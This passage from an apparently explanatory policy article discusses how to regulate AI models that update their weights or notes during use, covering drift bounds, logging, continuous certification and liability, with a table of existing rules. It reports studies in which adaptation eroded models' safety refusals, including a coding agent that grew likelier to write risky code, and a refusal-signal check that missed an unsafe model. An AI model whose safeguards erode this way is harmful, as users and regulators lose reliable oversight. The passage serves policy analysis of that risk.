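The first is a drift bound, which would require a new evaluation if the deployed model moved more than a set, measurable distance from the version that evaluators tested. That distance is hard to choose. Bakman and colleagues' fragile 3B model lost most of its safeguards after one very small step, so a limit on weight changes that allowed useful learning might also allow that failure. A limit on changes in behaviour would be more relevant, but measuring those changes would require running tests. Certified regions would make the best drift bounds if anyone could compute useful ones for large language models.

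Barez also wants detailed logs of what a model learned in use. For adapters that exist only briefly, the recipe and hash described in the previous section would serve as the log. Logging is the easiest proposal to adopt now, and it would help determine whether the original training or later learning caused a harm, which Barez calls incident attribution.

Another proposal is to keep a model's safety behaviour in stable parts, separate from the parts that can learn. Training only an adapter already leaves the base weights fixed, but this doesn't protect the model's behaviour, because its output depends on both the base weights and the adapter. Antonelli and colleagues trained only adapters and still weakened the models' safeguards. A separate output filter that never learns would be better protected, though it would miss harms that no single message reveals.

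Barez hopes researchers will eventually be able to check a model's internal safety mechanisms after each update, which could be faster than testing its answers. But a check that looked only for a refusal signal would have passed Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which was unsafe but still had that signal.

The last proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators would see a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Evaluators would also report how long their results remain valid. Continuous certification suits a service that keeps its updates. Periodic tests may be enough for a service that resets after every query if its learning procedure and users stay much the same, because a good sample of adapted variants should then remain representative for longer.

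### Is it only better memory?

Legislators may not need new rules for models that update their weights in use. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a Lawfare article, raises the possibility that test-time training will amount to little more than better memory or a longer context window. If a model learns only a user's projects and preferences, it may raise no major new concerns for regulators, and new rules would add costs for little benefit.

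Some evidence fits this modest view. In Saka's test, a model updated on a document didn't even remember the document's facts well. Written notes also worked better than weight updates in Liu, Chen and colleagues' comparison on mathematical problems.

But better memory can be harmful. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested became much less likely to refuse requests for risky code after it saved notes about its own work, although its weights never changed. Antonelli and colleagues found that weight updates can have similar effects, even when they trained models only on the user's prompt. These results support testing how a system behaves after it adapts, whether it stores what it learned in text or in weights, but they don't show that every such system needs a new licence.

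Wilf-Townsend also considers what would go wrong if the modest view were mistaken and learning in use changed what models can do. The AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to decide which models need the strictest rules, which would be a poorer guide to a model's abilities if it gained some of them later. Rules aimed at developers' conduct would also be less effective if users made the important changes.

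Liability would be harder to assign too. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer takes effective steps to prevent a model from discriminating by race, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't detect it, and the developer, who understands the technology best, no longer controls the model. Monitoring each agent's copy might find the problem, but it could also expose private information about clients.

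### Which rules assess a procedure?

The FDA's predetermined change control plans and the AI Act's exception for planned changes are the clearest existing examples of rules for assessing a process of change. The other laws and frameworks mostly assess one version and call for a new assessment when it changes enough.

| Rules | What they assess | An update made for one query |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | The device, the planned changes and the method for testing them | Possible in principle as an automatic local change |
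| China's device rules | Each locked version | Not allowed while the device is in use |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system and the changes its provider planned | Possible if planned, but the required detail is unclear |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | One model over its life cycle | No specific rule |
| Company frameworks, 2024–2025 versions | A model, then later versions with notable gains or major changes in use | No specific rule |

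Even the first and third rows leave the main technical question to the applicant. A company could describe its learning rule accurately, test ten adapted variants and report that all were safe, but a sample that small could easily miss a failure that affects one user in a hundred. Regulators could close much of this gap without a new law by asking applicants how they chose the adaptation contexts, how many they tested, and how bad the worst variant was.
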